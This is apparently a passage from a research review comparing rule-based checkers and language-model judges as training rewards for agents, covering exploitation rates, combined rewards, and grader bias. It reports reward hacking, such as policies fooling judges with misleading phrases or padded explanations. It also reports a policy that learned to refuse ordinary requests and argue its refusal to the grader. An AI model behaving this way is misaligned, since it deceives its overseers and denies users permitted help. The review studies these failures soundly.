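Every 25 iterations, the researchers counted how many of the credits the policy had newly earned on the grading criteria all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, the rejected share of new medical credits rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 under the weak judge and then lost a quarter of their gain. Under the strong judge, they improved until the end of training. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge about as much as the small policy did.

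Wan and colleagues recorded verdicts from both the judge and OSWorld's rules on every training rollout. With CUAJudge as the judge, the Qwen3-VL-8B policy's pass rate rose during training by 30.1 points according to the judge but only 5.1 according to the rules. With SeekJudge, the rises were 13.7 and 9.5 points. Some of the successes that only a judge recognised may have been real, but the rules were wrong too rarely for this to explain the 25-point gap with CUAJudge.

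Resistance to exploitation is evidently not enough to make a judge a good training signal. OS-Themis's pass rate rose only 2.9 points more than the rules' did, the smallest gap of the three judges, but the policy trained on it finished well behind the one trained on rules. OS-Themis was much stricter than the rules throughout, so it may have withheld reward from many useful attempts.

In MobileJudgeBench, more accurate judges came closer to the rule's training results. At the best checkpoint, Qwen trailed the rule by 10.4 points, GPT-5.2 by 8.9 and GPT-5-mini by 6.6. All three judges date from 2025, and newer ones may come closer. But GPT-5-mini trailed even though it agreed with people nearly as often as the rule did, so matching the rule's accuracy on old trajectories might not be enough to match its results in training.

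The mathematics experiments suggest that a better training signal must also be harder to fool. Fine-tuning made the reviewer more accurate on ordinary answers, but it also raised its acceptance rate for wrong answers that opened with a misleading phrase from 21.7% to 35.0%. In a study of verifiers, Plesner and colleagues likewise found that agreement with a reference poorly predicted training results.

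Huang and colleagues did find a reviewer that was harder to fool, xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning that a trick answer could steer. It accepted about 1% or fewer of the trick answers in the main families they tested. In training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the policy's score on a hard competition test reached 21.7, compared with 15.3 with the checker alone. This seems to conflict with the evidence from open-ended tasks, where policies exploited judges that didn't reason. The difference may be that xVerify compares an answer with a known correct one, which a judge of agents usually doesn't have.

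For computer use, *OSReward* offers reward models trained to avoid false passes, which match commercial judges at a small fraction of the cost of frontier ones. Given the mathematics results, judging recorded trajectories well is a good reason to try such a model in training, but it does not yet show that the model will be reliable there.

Even a judge that applies its criteria well can reward the wrong thing. In the medical run with the strong judge, the frontier panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. Training had made answers more complete but also longer and less accurate, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain. A checker can also reward the wrong thing if its script leaves something out.

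## The case for combining a checker with a judge

Some research teams argue that training on the verdicts of a checker and a judge together should work better than training on either one alone, because the two make different mistakes. Two studies trained agents on a checker, on a judge and on a combination, and the combination did best in both studies.

In the spreadsheet task, the script would catch the unsaved file that a judge may pass, and the judge may notice the deleted column that the script doesn't check for. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced Agent World Model, describes real cases of both kinds. One agent had to create a routine in an app, and the database looked the same before and after. A script that checked for a change would have failed the attempt, although the trajectory showed that it had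 succeeded. Another agent, misled by an error, created a duplicate event and added a session to the duplicate. Its tool calls succeeded, so a judge reading only the trajectory could have passed it, but the database showed that the intended event hadn't changed.

### When two graders beat one

The gain depends on the rule for combining the verdicts. Suppose a checker and a judge each pass 20% of failures and reject 10% of successes, and their mistakes are independent. As before, J is 1 minus the sum of these two error rates.

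| Rule for passing an attempt | Failures passed | Successes rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader alone | 20% | 10% | 0.70 |
| Both must pass it | 4% | 19% | 0.77 |
| Either may pass it | 36% | 1% | 0.63 |

Accepting either verdict is worse here than using one grader, but it would be the better rule if the two error rates were swapped. Combining the graders would change nothing if both erred on exactly the same attempts.

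*R2E-Gym* (2025) offers evidence that checkers and judges make different mistakes when grading software agents. Its agent made 26 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked bug reports and feature requests from real code repositories, and a grader picked one attempt to submit. The agent solved 43.7% of the issues when model-written tests picked the attempt, 42.8% when a fine-tuned judge did, and 51.0% when the two were combined. A perfect picker would have reached 64.4%.

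The tests failed mostly by producing ties. On most issues, fewer than one test in five separated the top-ranked correct patches from the incorrect ones. The judge relied partly on the agent's own commentary, and its accuracy fell from 71.8% to 68.8% without that commentary. On one failed attempt, the judge's attention concentrated on passages where the agent announced that its fix worked. The combined method kept the attempts the judge ranked highest, then chose among them mainly by tests passed and used the judge's score to break ties. These results concern selecting among finished attempts, so the agent could not learn what either grader would wrongly accept.

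In training, how the graders are combined also determines which one the policy can exploit. *SearchArt* (2026), which trains search agents, applies a rule first and calls a judge only when the rule is inconclusive. The rule can accept an answer but never reject one, so this is the "either may pass it" design. Huang and colleagues used nearly the same design for mathematics, and their policy still learned to fool the reviewing model.

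Weighted sums have a different weakness, which is that a high score from the judge can make up for a failed check. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how an environment will respond to an agent, combines a judge's score with a pass/fail rule at nine to one, and credits the rule with limiting reward hacking. But with those weights, an attempt that fails the rule and gets a perfect score from the judge earns 0.90, while one that passes and gets 0.8 from the judge earns only 0.82. Masud and colleagues advise against sums that allow this, and recommend using the tests as a gate. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) takes a middle course for office-style work, adding up weighted results from code and a judge but capping the total when an attempt breaks a "red-line" requirement.

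### Tests plus a reward model for software agents

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a judge for software agents and then used it as a reward. The judge is a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, three billion of them active at a time. It reads the full trajectory and the final patch, then answers YES or NO. Its score s, between 0 and 1, is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

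The judge was trained on about 100,000 trajectories, which the team labelled by running unit tests. Because it was trained to predict a checker's verdicts, the "judge alone" arm in this study still depends indirectly on programmatic grading. The judge also needed a long context window, since it could score only 12.5% of trajectories at 32,000 tokens, compared with 99.5% at 128,000.

The combined reward for an attempt is

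- 1 + s if the tests pass
- s if the agent finishes but the tests fail
- −0.5 + s if the agent doesn't finish

This meets the objection to weighted sums, because a failed attempt can never earn more than a passing one. Within a group, the judge mainly decides how attempts with the same test result compare. Here are the advantages for a hypothetical group of four finished attempts:

| Tests | Judge's score | Advantage, tests alone | Advantage, judge alone | Advantage, combined |
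|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.9 | +1.00 | +1.37 | +1.29 |
| Pass | 0.4 | +1.00 | −0.34 | +0.57 |
| Fail | 0.6 | −1.00 | +0.34 | −0.57 |
| Fail | 0.1 | −1.00 | −1.37 | −1.29 |

Training on the judge alone would discourage a patch that passes and encourage one that fails. The combined reward is positive for the passing patch and negative for the failing one.

The protection disappears when every attempt in a group gets the same test result. Tests alone would give no training signal for that group, so only the judge's scores would separate the attempts. Suppose four attempts all pass and the judge scores them 0.95, 0.93, 0.93 and 0.91. After normalisation, the first has an advantage of +1.41 and the last −1.41, so training would push the policy away from a passing patch over a difference of 0.04 in the judge's scores. Part of the training signal added by combining the two therefore comes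 from groups in which the tests can't correct the judge's errors. Shum and colleagues removed problems that were too easy or too hard, which should make such groups less common.

They trained four copies of one agent, a Qwen3 model that had already learned from example trajectories. Each copy had a different reward: the combination, the judge alone, the tests alone, or a second judge with poorer calibration, whose scores were a less reliable guide to the chance of success. Training used GSPO, a variant of GRPO with the same group-based advantages, and 16 rollouts per problem.

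On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained on the combination solved 54.8% of the issues, compared with 51.8% for tests alone, a lead of 15 issues out of 500. The judge alone produced faster progress at first but weaker results later on. The team also ran the agents on four other benchmarks, with these success rates in percent:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
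|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Judge alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated judge | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The combination scored highest on every benchmark, beating the judge by 1.2 to 2.7 points and the tests by 1.5 to 2.5. The judge and the tests were within half a point on three benchmarks, and the judge led by 1.3 points on Terminal Bench. This is a good result for the judge, although its training data came partly from the same collections as the agent's, and the team compared versions of the judge on SWE-bench Verified. The agent trained with the poorly calibrated judge solved about half to two thirds as many tasks as the other agents.

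### Why two equally good pickers trained different agents

The weak judge had not looked weak on the usual measure, best-of-k, which is how often the judge's top-scored attempt out of k is correct. Shum and colleagues had earlier seen the same thing with two small judges, A and B. Choosing attempts by their scores improved success by 4.7 points with A and 4.5 with B, but when the judges were used as training rewards, A produced steady improvement while B's run became unstable and collapsed.

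Best-of-k depends only on which attempt scores highest, while group-based training uses every score. For example, with two correct attempts and two wrong ones, one judge might give the correct attempts 0.9 and 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.2 and 0.1. Another might give the correct attempts 0.9 and 0.2 and the wrong ones 0.8 and 0.7. Best-of-4 would select a correct attempt with either judge. But in training, the second judge's scores would give the correct attempt it scored 0.2 an advantage of −1.67 and both wrong attempts positive advantages.

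Shum and colleagues propose two further measures. One is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. In the example, the first judge orders all four pairs of a success and a failure correctly, so its AUC is 1. The second orders two of the four correctly, so its AUC is 0.5. Judge A's AUC was 0.095 higher than judge B's.

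The other measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researchers sort trajectories into ten bins by score and calculate

ECE = Σ (share of trajectories in the bin) × |success rate in the bin − average score in the bin|

If attempts scored around 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, that bin has a gap of 0.3. A's calibration error was about a third of B's.

The case for AUC is stronger than the case for calibration. The paper's appendix argues that a perfectly calibrated judge gives, on average, the same update as true success labels, but this doesn't hold in general. If half of all attempts succeed, a judge that scores every attempt 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but gives the policy nothing to learn from. Poor calibration can also be harmless. Halving all of a well-calibrated judge's scores would ruin its calibration, but dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel the change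 and leave every advantage the same. Calibration matters more in the combined reward, where the size of s is weighed against the fixed point for passing the tests, and in PPO, which doesn't compare attempts within a group. *BoostAPR* (2026), which used PPO to train program repair, got its best result, 40.7%, from a reward model that learned both absolute scores and rankings, compared with 39.2% for scores alone and 38.8% for rankings alone.

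AUC also has a weakness as a guide to training. Shum and colleagues calculated it over 16,000 trajectories pooled from 500 issues, so most pairs compare attempts at different issues. Group-based training compares only attempts at the same issue. A judge could raise its AUC by recognising easy issues without telling good patches from bad ones on the same issue. *BoostAPR* suggests that reward models that see the issue description may take this shortcut, and its best reward model saw only the patch. An AUC calculated separately for each issue would be closer to what the training algorithm uses.

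The experiment can't establish which property caused B's failure, because the two judges also learned from different data. Both had 20,000 trajectories. A's had two successes for every failure and came from several models and collections, while B's had one success for every four failures and came from one collection, with none generated by the agent's model family. The poorly calibrated judge in the main comparison had only 5,000 trajectories, also from one collection. Any of these differences might have made a judge unreliable on the attempts it scored during the agent's training.

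When the team varied the ratio of successes to failures in the judge's training data, AUC on one agent's trajectories stayed between 0.778 and 0.805, while calibration error ranged from 0.080 to 0.349. Training agents on those judges would have been a cleaner test of calibration's effect, because AUC barely changed. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) also found that, on 56 attempts at a web-shopping task, one judge ranked the attempts better than another (a rank correlation of 0.410 against 0.370) but gave scores further from the true rewards (an average difference of 0.336 against 0.288). That study trained no agents on either judge.

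The finished SWE-RM judge had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, depending on which agent it graded. This means that if one attempt passed the tests and another failed, the judge scored the failed attempt higher more than a fifth of the time. Even so, an agent trained with the judge did about as well on the four additional benchmarks as one trained with the tests.

### Code, a judge and both on synthetic tools

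Wang and colleagues also combined the signals, but let the judge make the final decision. They used GPT-5 to write 1,000 small software environments, such as a shopping platform, each with a database and about 35 tools for the agent to call. For each task, GPT-5 also wrote a checker that compares the database before and after the attempt. They trained Qwen3 agents of three sizes with GRPO on 3,315 tasks from 526 of these environments.

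The judge-only arm based its reward on the agent's trajectory. The code-only arm based its reward, either 1 or 0, on the database comparison and the agent's final answer. In the combined arm, GPT-5 set the reward after reading both the trajectory and the checker's findings. It could overrule the checker and, unlike the code-only arm, give 0.1 for partial completion.

The team tested the agents on three outside benchmarks: BFCLv3, which tests function calling; τ²-bench, which simulates customer service; and MCP-Universe, which uses real online tools. For τ²-bench, "1 try" is the average success rate of single attempts, and "4 tries" is the share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts. The scores for the untrained models come from the paper's main results.

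| Agent size | Reward | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench, 1 try | τ²-bench, 4 tries | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Untrained | 54.92 | 15.83 | 34.89 | 6.15 |
| | Judge only | 51.92 | 15.65 | 35.97 | 6.70 |
| | Code only | 55.66 | 14.93 | 32.01 | 6.15 |
| | Combined | 64.50 | 22.57 | 43.89 | 6.70 |
| 8B | Untrained | 53.83 | 26.44 | 50.72 | 6.70 |
| | Judge only | 55.46 | 26.44 | 52.52 | 10.62 |
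| | Code only | 60.00 | 29.59 | 52.88 | 5.59 |
| | Combined | 65.94 | 33.45 | 55.40 | 11.17 |
| 14B | Untrained | 61.25 | 36.69 | 55.40 | 8.38 |
| | Judge only | 65.44 | 31.03 | 55.76 | 10.62 |
| | Code only | 65.04 | 29.50 | 53.60 | 8.38 |
| | Combined | 70.18 | 39.03 | 57.19 | 12.29 |

The combined reward was best in 11 of the 12 comparisons and tied with the judge in the other. Some of its leads were large, such as eight points over the judge for the 14B agent's single tries on τ²-bench.

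The paper also claims that the judge alone performed worst and that code alone improved on it, but the table doesn't support this. For the 4B agent, code led only on BFCLv3. For the 8B agent, it led in three columns but had about half the judge's score on MCP-Universe. For the 14B agent, it trailed in all four. Overall, the judge scored higher in eight of the 12 comparisons. Code's advantage is mostly on BFCLv3, and many of the other differences are small. The gap on MCP-Universe for the 4B agent appears to be a single task.

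Training the 14B agent on either the checker alone or the judge alone also lowered its single-try score on τ²-bench by more than five points, so on that benchmark the combination beat two rewards that had made the agent worse. Bugs in the environments may be part of the reason. GPT-5.1 reviewed 100 environments and found bugs in 74. The automatic repair step fixed code that crashed, but it didn't look for checkers that ran properly and tested the wrong thing. The code-only arm therefore shows how well unreviewed, machine-written checkers work in buggy software, and carefully written ones might do much better.

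The only evidence about the combined judge's reliability is a test of its consistency. GPT-5.1 graded 100 trajectories five times each, and on 9.2% of them at least one verdict differed from the majority. This test does not measure accuracy, because a judge can give the same wrong verdict all five times.

### Why the combination's win does not rank the two sources

A combined arm has more information than an arm that uses only tests or only a judge. If it beats tests alone, the judge has probably added something the tests lacked, although in SWE-RM the switch from pass/fail to graded rewards could account for some of the gain. If it beats the judge alone, the tests have added something too. Each source can add something regardless of which is better on its own. For example, a judge that could detect only deleted columns would be useless as a replacement for a spreadsheet checker but would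 still improve it.

The difference Δ between judge-trained and checker-trained agents therefore depends only on the single-source arms. In SWE-RM, those arms nearly tied on the four additional benchmarks. In Agent World Model, the judge-trained arm won eight comparisons and lost four, with no consistent pattern across agent sizes. Supporters of combining can fairly point out that two graders of similar quality with different faults would be expected to produce such results. Adding a good judge looks worthwhile for a developer who already has a checker, and in Agent World Model the judging cost only about $1.80 per training step. But the combined rewards in both studies require a checker for every training task, so they can't be used for tasks that only a judge can grade.

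## Which measure of success counts as the truth

Researchers have to grade the finished agents to find out which reward trained the better one. In most head-to-head studies, the grader also supplied the reward in one arm, so that arm was trained on the same criteria used to test it. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* tests its phone agents with AndroidWorld's rules, Wan and colleagues test their desktop agents with OSWorld's, and Shum and colleagues test software agents with unit tests. *PRO-CUA* instead uses a GPT-5 judge to decide which of its web agents' attempts succeeded.

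| Agents | Rewards compared | Success measure | Arm the measure favours | Best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | AndroidWorld's rules, three judges | AndroidWorld's rules | Rules | Rules |
| Desktop | OSWorld's rules, three judges | OSWorld's rules | Rules | SeekJudge |
| Software | Unit tests, a judge, both | Unit tests | Tests | Both |
| Web | Matching reference actions, a model's grades for each step | GPT-5 judge | Model's grades | Model's grades |

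### How a grader's errors can reverse a result

Suppose the judge-trained policy truly succeeds on 40% of the test tasks and the checker-trained policy on 38%, so that Δ is 2 points. If a grader passes a share r of a policy's real successes and a share f of its failures, it will report

reported success = r × S + f × (1 − S)

where S is the true success rate. When r and f are the same for both policies, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by r − f, which is the quantity J from the discussion of GRPO. Equal errors therefore shrink the gap but keep the order, as long as the grader passes successes more often than failures. Unequal errors can do almost anything, as these hypothetical cases show:

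| The grader's errors | Judge-trained policy (truly 40%) | Checker-trained policy (truly 38%) | Reported lead for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 38.0 | +2.0 |
| Misses 20% of both policies' successes | 32.0 | 30.4 | +1.6 |
| Passes 20% of both policies' failures | 52.0 | 50.4 | +1.6 |
| Misses 30% of the judge-trained policy's successes and 10% of the other's | 28.0 | 34.2 | −6.2 |
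| Passes 20% of the judge-trained policy's failures and 10% of the other's | 52.0 | 44.2 | +7.8 |

In the fourth case, the checker recognises 70% of the better policy's successes and 90% of the other's, so the better policy appears to lose by six points. A much smaller difference would also reverse the order. If the checker recognises 90% of the checker-trained policy's successes and 85% of the other policy's, the worse policy still comes out ahead.

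Training on a grader tends to create this kind of imbalance. A policy earns reward only for the successes its grader recognises, so it learns to succeed in ways that grader can detect. In the spreadsheet task, a script that checks for the original file name will teach the policy to keep that name. A policy trained with a judge isn't taught to do this, and may save a correct spreadsheet as a new copy that the script then rejects. Training also rewards any failures the grader accepts. Both effects raise the reported score of the arm trained on the same grader used in the test.

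Researchers therefore know the likely direction of the bias before they see the results. The result is informative if the disadvantaged arm wins anyway, but ambiguous if the favored arm wins, because a better reward and a familiar grader would both produce that win.

### What the published wins are worth

SeekJudge beat the rules by an average of 3.3 points across the six settings, despite the bias in the rules' favor. Wan and colleagues estimate the standard error of that average at 1.15 points, based on three pairs of repeated runs. The bias was probably modest, though, because the test tasks were separate from the training tasks and had their own scripts. The rule arm could learn what OSWorld's scripts generally reward, but not the quirks of the test scripts.

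SeekJudge's reward also depended partly on the rules. A small model turns SeekJudge's scores into a reward, and the researchers fitted it on about 1,000 attempts by the untrained policies, which OSWorld's rules had labelled. The reward may therefore have favoured what the rules accept. As a check, they repeated one setting, UI-TARS on Impress, with a version fitted on three existing collections of trajectories. Test success dropped from 38.8% to 36.5%, still well above the rule arm's 30.4%. This is reassuring, but it covers only one setting, and rules had also labelled one of the three collections.

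The bias favors the rule on phone tasks, so the study calls the rule's win there an upper bound. Training and testing also overlap more than in the desktop study. The agents trained on variations of 38 of the 116 test templates, so the same scripts computed rewards and scored the test. The rule arm led the GPT-5-mini arm by about 7.7 tasks, of which about 5.6 came from the 61 easy templates and about two from the 55 harder ones, which no arm trained on. This split assumes that each arm's best checkpoint was the same for both sets.

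A rough calculation shows how much of the 6.6-point lead grading errors could explain. AndroidWorld's rules disagreed with human annotators on about 11 of 205 trajectories, of which 78 were successes according to the annotators. There are two extreme cases:

- If all 11 disagreements were missed successes, the rules miss 14% of successes. If only the judge-trained policy suffered from this, its true success rate would be about 35%, compared with 37% for the rule arm.
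- If all 11 were false passes, the rules pass about 9% of failures. If only the rule-trained policy benefited, its true success rate would be about 31%, compared with 30% for the judge arm.

Only a small lead remains at either extreme. More of it would remain if the errors were spread more evenly, so some of the rule's advantage is probably real. But those 205 trajectories came from other agents, and training on the rules could have made false passes more common in the rule arm than in that sample.

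*PRO-CUA* trains web agents one step at a time. The current agent explores live websites, a model grades candidate next actions and the reasoning behind them at the states the agent reaches, and the agent trains on those grades. Agents trained this way beat those rewarded for matching reference actions on three online web benchmarks, but a model also judged success on the benchmarks, and that bias would favor the agents trained on a model's grades. Training and evaluation overlap less than in the phone study, because one model graded single steps during training and GPT-5 graded success at the end. The arms also differed in how much data they could use, because the rule-based reward needed successful trajectories or reference actions, whereas the model could also grade steps from failed attempts.

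The software study used unit tests to score agents trained on tests, on a judge or on both, which biases the comparison towards training on tests. Agents trained on both still beat those trained on tests alone. Agents trained on the judge nearly tied with those trained on tests on four additional benchmarks, which is slight evidence for the judge given the same bias. However, the judge had learned to predict test results, so the scoring may have favored it too.

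### How often checkers get it wrong

The more errors a grader makes, the more it can bias the comparison. In the web benchmarks that Lù and colleagues studied, the rules missed 44% of real successes, so they could miss many more from one policy than from another. The desktop rules that Wan and colleagues rechecked were wrong only about 5% of the time.

Unit tests have errors as well. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) cites an audit by Rajan (2026), which found that the tests for 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified accept an incorrect patch. This is a share of tasks, so the share of wrong patches that pass could be much lower. But training on similar tests rewards a policy for finding such patches, and a benchmark with the same weakness would count them as successes.

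An overall error rate doesn't show whether the errors fall equally on different agents. Gan, He and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, which ran four versions of a GPT-5.5 web agent on the same 165 tasks. Every version kept a running memory of its progress, two also received written guides to relevant procedures, and each had a limit of either 15 or 25 actions. The benchmark's checker marked the attempts, then human reviewers examined every attempt marked as a failure and overturned the verdict only when the evidence showed that the agent had done the task.

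| Version | Action limit | Passed by the checker | Successes after review | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 15 | 49 | 58 | 84% |
| Memory and guides | 15 | 49 | 61 | 80% |
| Memory | 25 | 43 | 57 | 75% |
| Memory and guides | 25 | 51 | 63 | 81% |

With 15 actions, the checker reported a tie between the two versions, but after review the version with guides was three tasks ahead. The version without guides appeared to do six tasks worse when it had more actions, but review reduced that difference to one task. These results all came from one underlying model and one set of tasks. A difference like the one between 84% and 75% would be enough to reverse the order of the hypothetical 40% and 38%.

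The checker missed many successes because of how the agent finished. It rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, overlooked changes the agent had made on the site, and failed attempts that reached a valid result but ended with an unacceptable stop action. In one case the agent worked out a driving time of about three hours and 24 minutes, then failed because it formatted its final actions incorrectly. Reinforcement learning on this checker would teach an agent to finish properly, but training on a judge that ignores formatting would not. Formatting matters if another program has to read the answer, but for a person who only wants the driving time, the checker's score would understate the judge-trained agent's performance.

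None of the agents in the audit had trained on the checker, so the results show how much recognition can vary but not how much training changes it. There was only one attempt per task in each version, and the differences between the versions with and without guides were not statistically significant. Reviewers didn't recheck the attempts that the checker had passed, so the shares in the table assume that those were all real successes.

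### How often judges get it wrong

Using a judge to measure success avoids strict formatting rules but introduces different errors. *OSReward* tested 27 judges on 1,019 human-labeled trajectories. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an incomplete task. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall and by about two to one among the strongest judges.

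GPT-5, which graded the web agents in *PRO-CUA*, was more balanced than most judges in *OSReward*'s tests, rejecting 13% of successes and passing 12% of failures. On a subset of 284 difficult trajectories, it rejected 57% of successes and passed 35% of failures. These figures may not carry over exactly to another study's prompt and tasks, but they suggest that the judge becomes unreliable when a failed attempt looks like a finished one. An agent trained on a judge's rewards may produce more such attempts, because judges often reward them.

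The prompt can change a judge's errors as much as the choice of model does. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, GPT-5-mini recognised 61.9% of successes with one judging method and 95.5% with another. The study also tested whether each of 30 combinations of method and model could rank 24 agents in the same order as human annotators. (Each "agent" was one of four models on one of six benchmarks.) Two combinations with almost the same accuracy gave very different rankings:

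| | SPA-Bench's method with Qwen2.5-VL | AndroidArena's method with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.1% | 79.0% |
| Successes recognised | 98.2% | 66.9% |
| Average error in an agent's success rate | 17.3 points | 14.8 points |
| Rank correlation with human labels | 0.92 | 0.69 |

The Qwen judge passed so many failures that its success rates were further from the truth than the Claude judge's, but it ranked the agents much better. This may be because it was lenient with nearly all the agents, while the Claude judge was harsher on some than on others. The best judge in the study, built on Gemini 3 Flash, had a rank correlation of 0.97. That is good enough for many leaderboards, but the agents in this study had not trained on the judges. A head-to-head study has to rank two policies after one of them has trained for thousands of attempts on a judge's rewards.

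Random inconsistency is less of a concern. *OSReward* found that running the same judge twice on the same trajectory changed 6–9% of verdicts. If these changes are equally likely for both policies, they add noise and shrink the gap between them without favouring either. A larger test can average out the noise.

Switching from a programmatic success measure to a judged one could substantially change results on desktop tasks. Even the best judges in *OSReward* disagreed with existing benchmarks' checkers on roughly a quarter of desktop verdicts. Agreement approached 90% on phones and was within about six points of that on the web. Checker errors explain some of the disagreement, but *OSReward* attributes the lower agreement on desktop tasks mainly to judges that accept failed attempts. A five-point difference between two desktop policies is small compared with the disagreement between judges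 and checkers.

### Grading every training rollout twice

Researchers can detect a grader's influence by running a second grader alongside it, as Wan and colleagues did when they recorded the rule-based score for every training rollout. The table gives their full results for Qwen3-VL-8B over 75 steps, in percentage points averaged over the three domains.

| Reward | Rise according to the reward | Rise according to the rules | Rise the rules did not confirm | Reward's pass rate minus the rules', start | Same difference, end |
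|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

At the start of training, CUAJudge passed fewer attempts than the rules did, so it would have seemed strict in a comparison on the untrained policy. By the end, its pass rate was 17.7 points higher than that of the rules. The judge had not changed, but the policy had moved towards attempts that CUAJudge accepted and the rules rejected. Using CUAJudge to mark the final test would have made the arm trained with it look far more successful than it did under the rules.

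Errors in the rules can't explain CUAJudge's 25-point gap, but rules that are wrong about 5% of the time could account for SeekJudge's 4.2-point gap. People could check a sample of the disputed rollouts to see how many were real successes.

The comparison also works in only one direction. The rule arm's zero is guaranteed because the same rules supplied both verdicts. If that policy had learned to satisfy a faulty script without doing the task, those attempts would appear in the table as real progress. To detect this, researchers would also have to run a judge on the rule arm's rollouts and have people settle the disagreements.

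### Grading against an exact answer

Another solution is to build a task in which a program can calculate the true score. Arunkumar and colleagues did this with access policies, programs that decide whether to allow or block an action. Each decision depends on ten features, such as the tool involved, the user's level of authorisation and any previous violations. The features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to check them all. A language model had to explain each decision by naming the features that caused it.

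The exact score is based on minimal sufficient reasons. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that determines the decision whatever values the other features take, and that no longer does so if any feature is removed from the set. An explanation's precision is the share of the features it lists that belong to at least one such reason. Its recall is the largest share of any single reason's features that it lists. The exact score is the F1 score of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision.

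The researchers then trained models with four billion parameters for 150 steps on deliberately flawed versions of this score, and also graded every rollout with the exact version. Before training, the model's exact score on 96 held-out cases was 0.731. The middle column below shows the training reward near the end of each run, and the last column shows the exact score on the held-out cases. Paired values are from two random seeds.

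| What the training reward measured | Training reward | Exact score |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Whether the named features settle the decision | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Recall only | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Whether the stated decision is right | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| The exact score for an outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.62, 0.46 | 0.88, 0.84 |
| The score with a language model identifying the named features | 1.00 | 0.87 |

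Grading each model by its own reward would put the models in badly the wrong order. The models trained on the second reward got nearly perfect marks but ended up worse than they started. That reward did not penalize naming extra features, so they padded their explanations. One late answer named eight features when three determined the decision. The models trained on the outdated policy looked worst, but their exact scores were among the best. The outdated policy gave the wrong level of reward but still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones, and group-based training mainly uses the ranking.

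The arm that used a language model in its reward did about as well as the arms with the exact reward, which averaged 0.87, but this result comes from one run. The model, Claude Haiku, only identified which features an explanation named, and a program checked whether they were the right ones. Identifying features this way is much easier than deciding from screenshots whether an agent did its task.

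The size of the drop in score also depended on details the researchers couldn't explain. In ten runs of a second implementation, models trained on the second reward again scored below the comparison models trained on the exact score, but by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the first implementation.

Researchers still have to choose what to measure, even when they can calculate it exactly. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real access policies, the model that had learned to pad its explanations got the highest F1 score, 0.779. It named nearly every feature, which gave it a recall of 0.965. Its precision tied for the lowest of any model, but the F1 score hid this by combining precision with recall.

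### Asking a stronger judge

For tasks with no exact answer, researchers sometimes use a more capable judge as the success measure. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* shows how this can fail, though it covers general chat requests rather than agent tasks. The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which labelled the training data for smaller judges and also scored the policies trained with those judges.

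The reference judge exposed the decline in policies trained on judges that don't reason. Policies trained on judges that reason before grading received rising scores from both their own judge and the reference judge. But when the researchers read the answers of one of these policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text to convince the grader that refusing was correct. The reference judge gave these answers high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick.

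A different judge on a different benchmark also gave the policy inflated scores. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and o4-mini at 79.8%. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another version, trained on a judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on them.

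Part of the problem was that the training judges had learned from the reference judge's written reasoning. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without that material, the resulting policies scored high with their own judges but not with the reference judge. This suggests measuring success with a judge unconnected to the training judge. But GPT-4.1 had taken no part in the training, and its verdicts show that this separation may not be enough. *OSReward* found a similar lack of independence among judges of computer-use agents. The top judges tended to make mistakes on the same difficult trajectories, and a majority vote of three was only about a point more accurate than the best single judge.

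Researchers can limit an agent's chances to persuade the judge by hiding its reasoning. In *OSReward*, hiding the reasoning but keeping the actions and screenshots lowered judges' accuracy by 1.8 points on average. Hiding the text of the actions as well lowered it by 7.2 points, because what an agent types is often evidence of what it did. A judge that marks the final test could therefore work without the reasoning, with a fairly small loss of accuracy, but it would still have to read what the agent typed.

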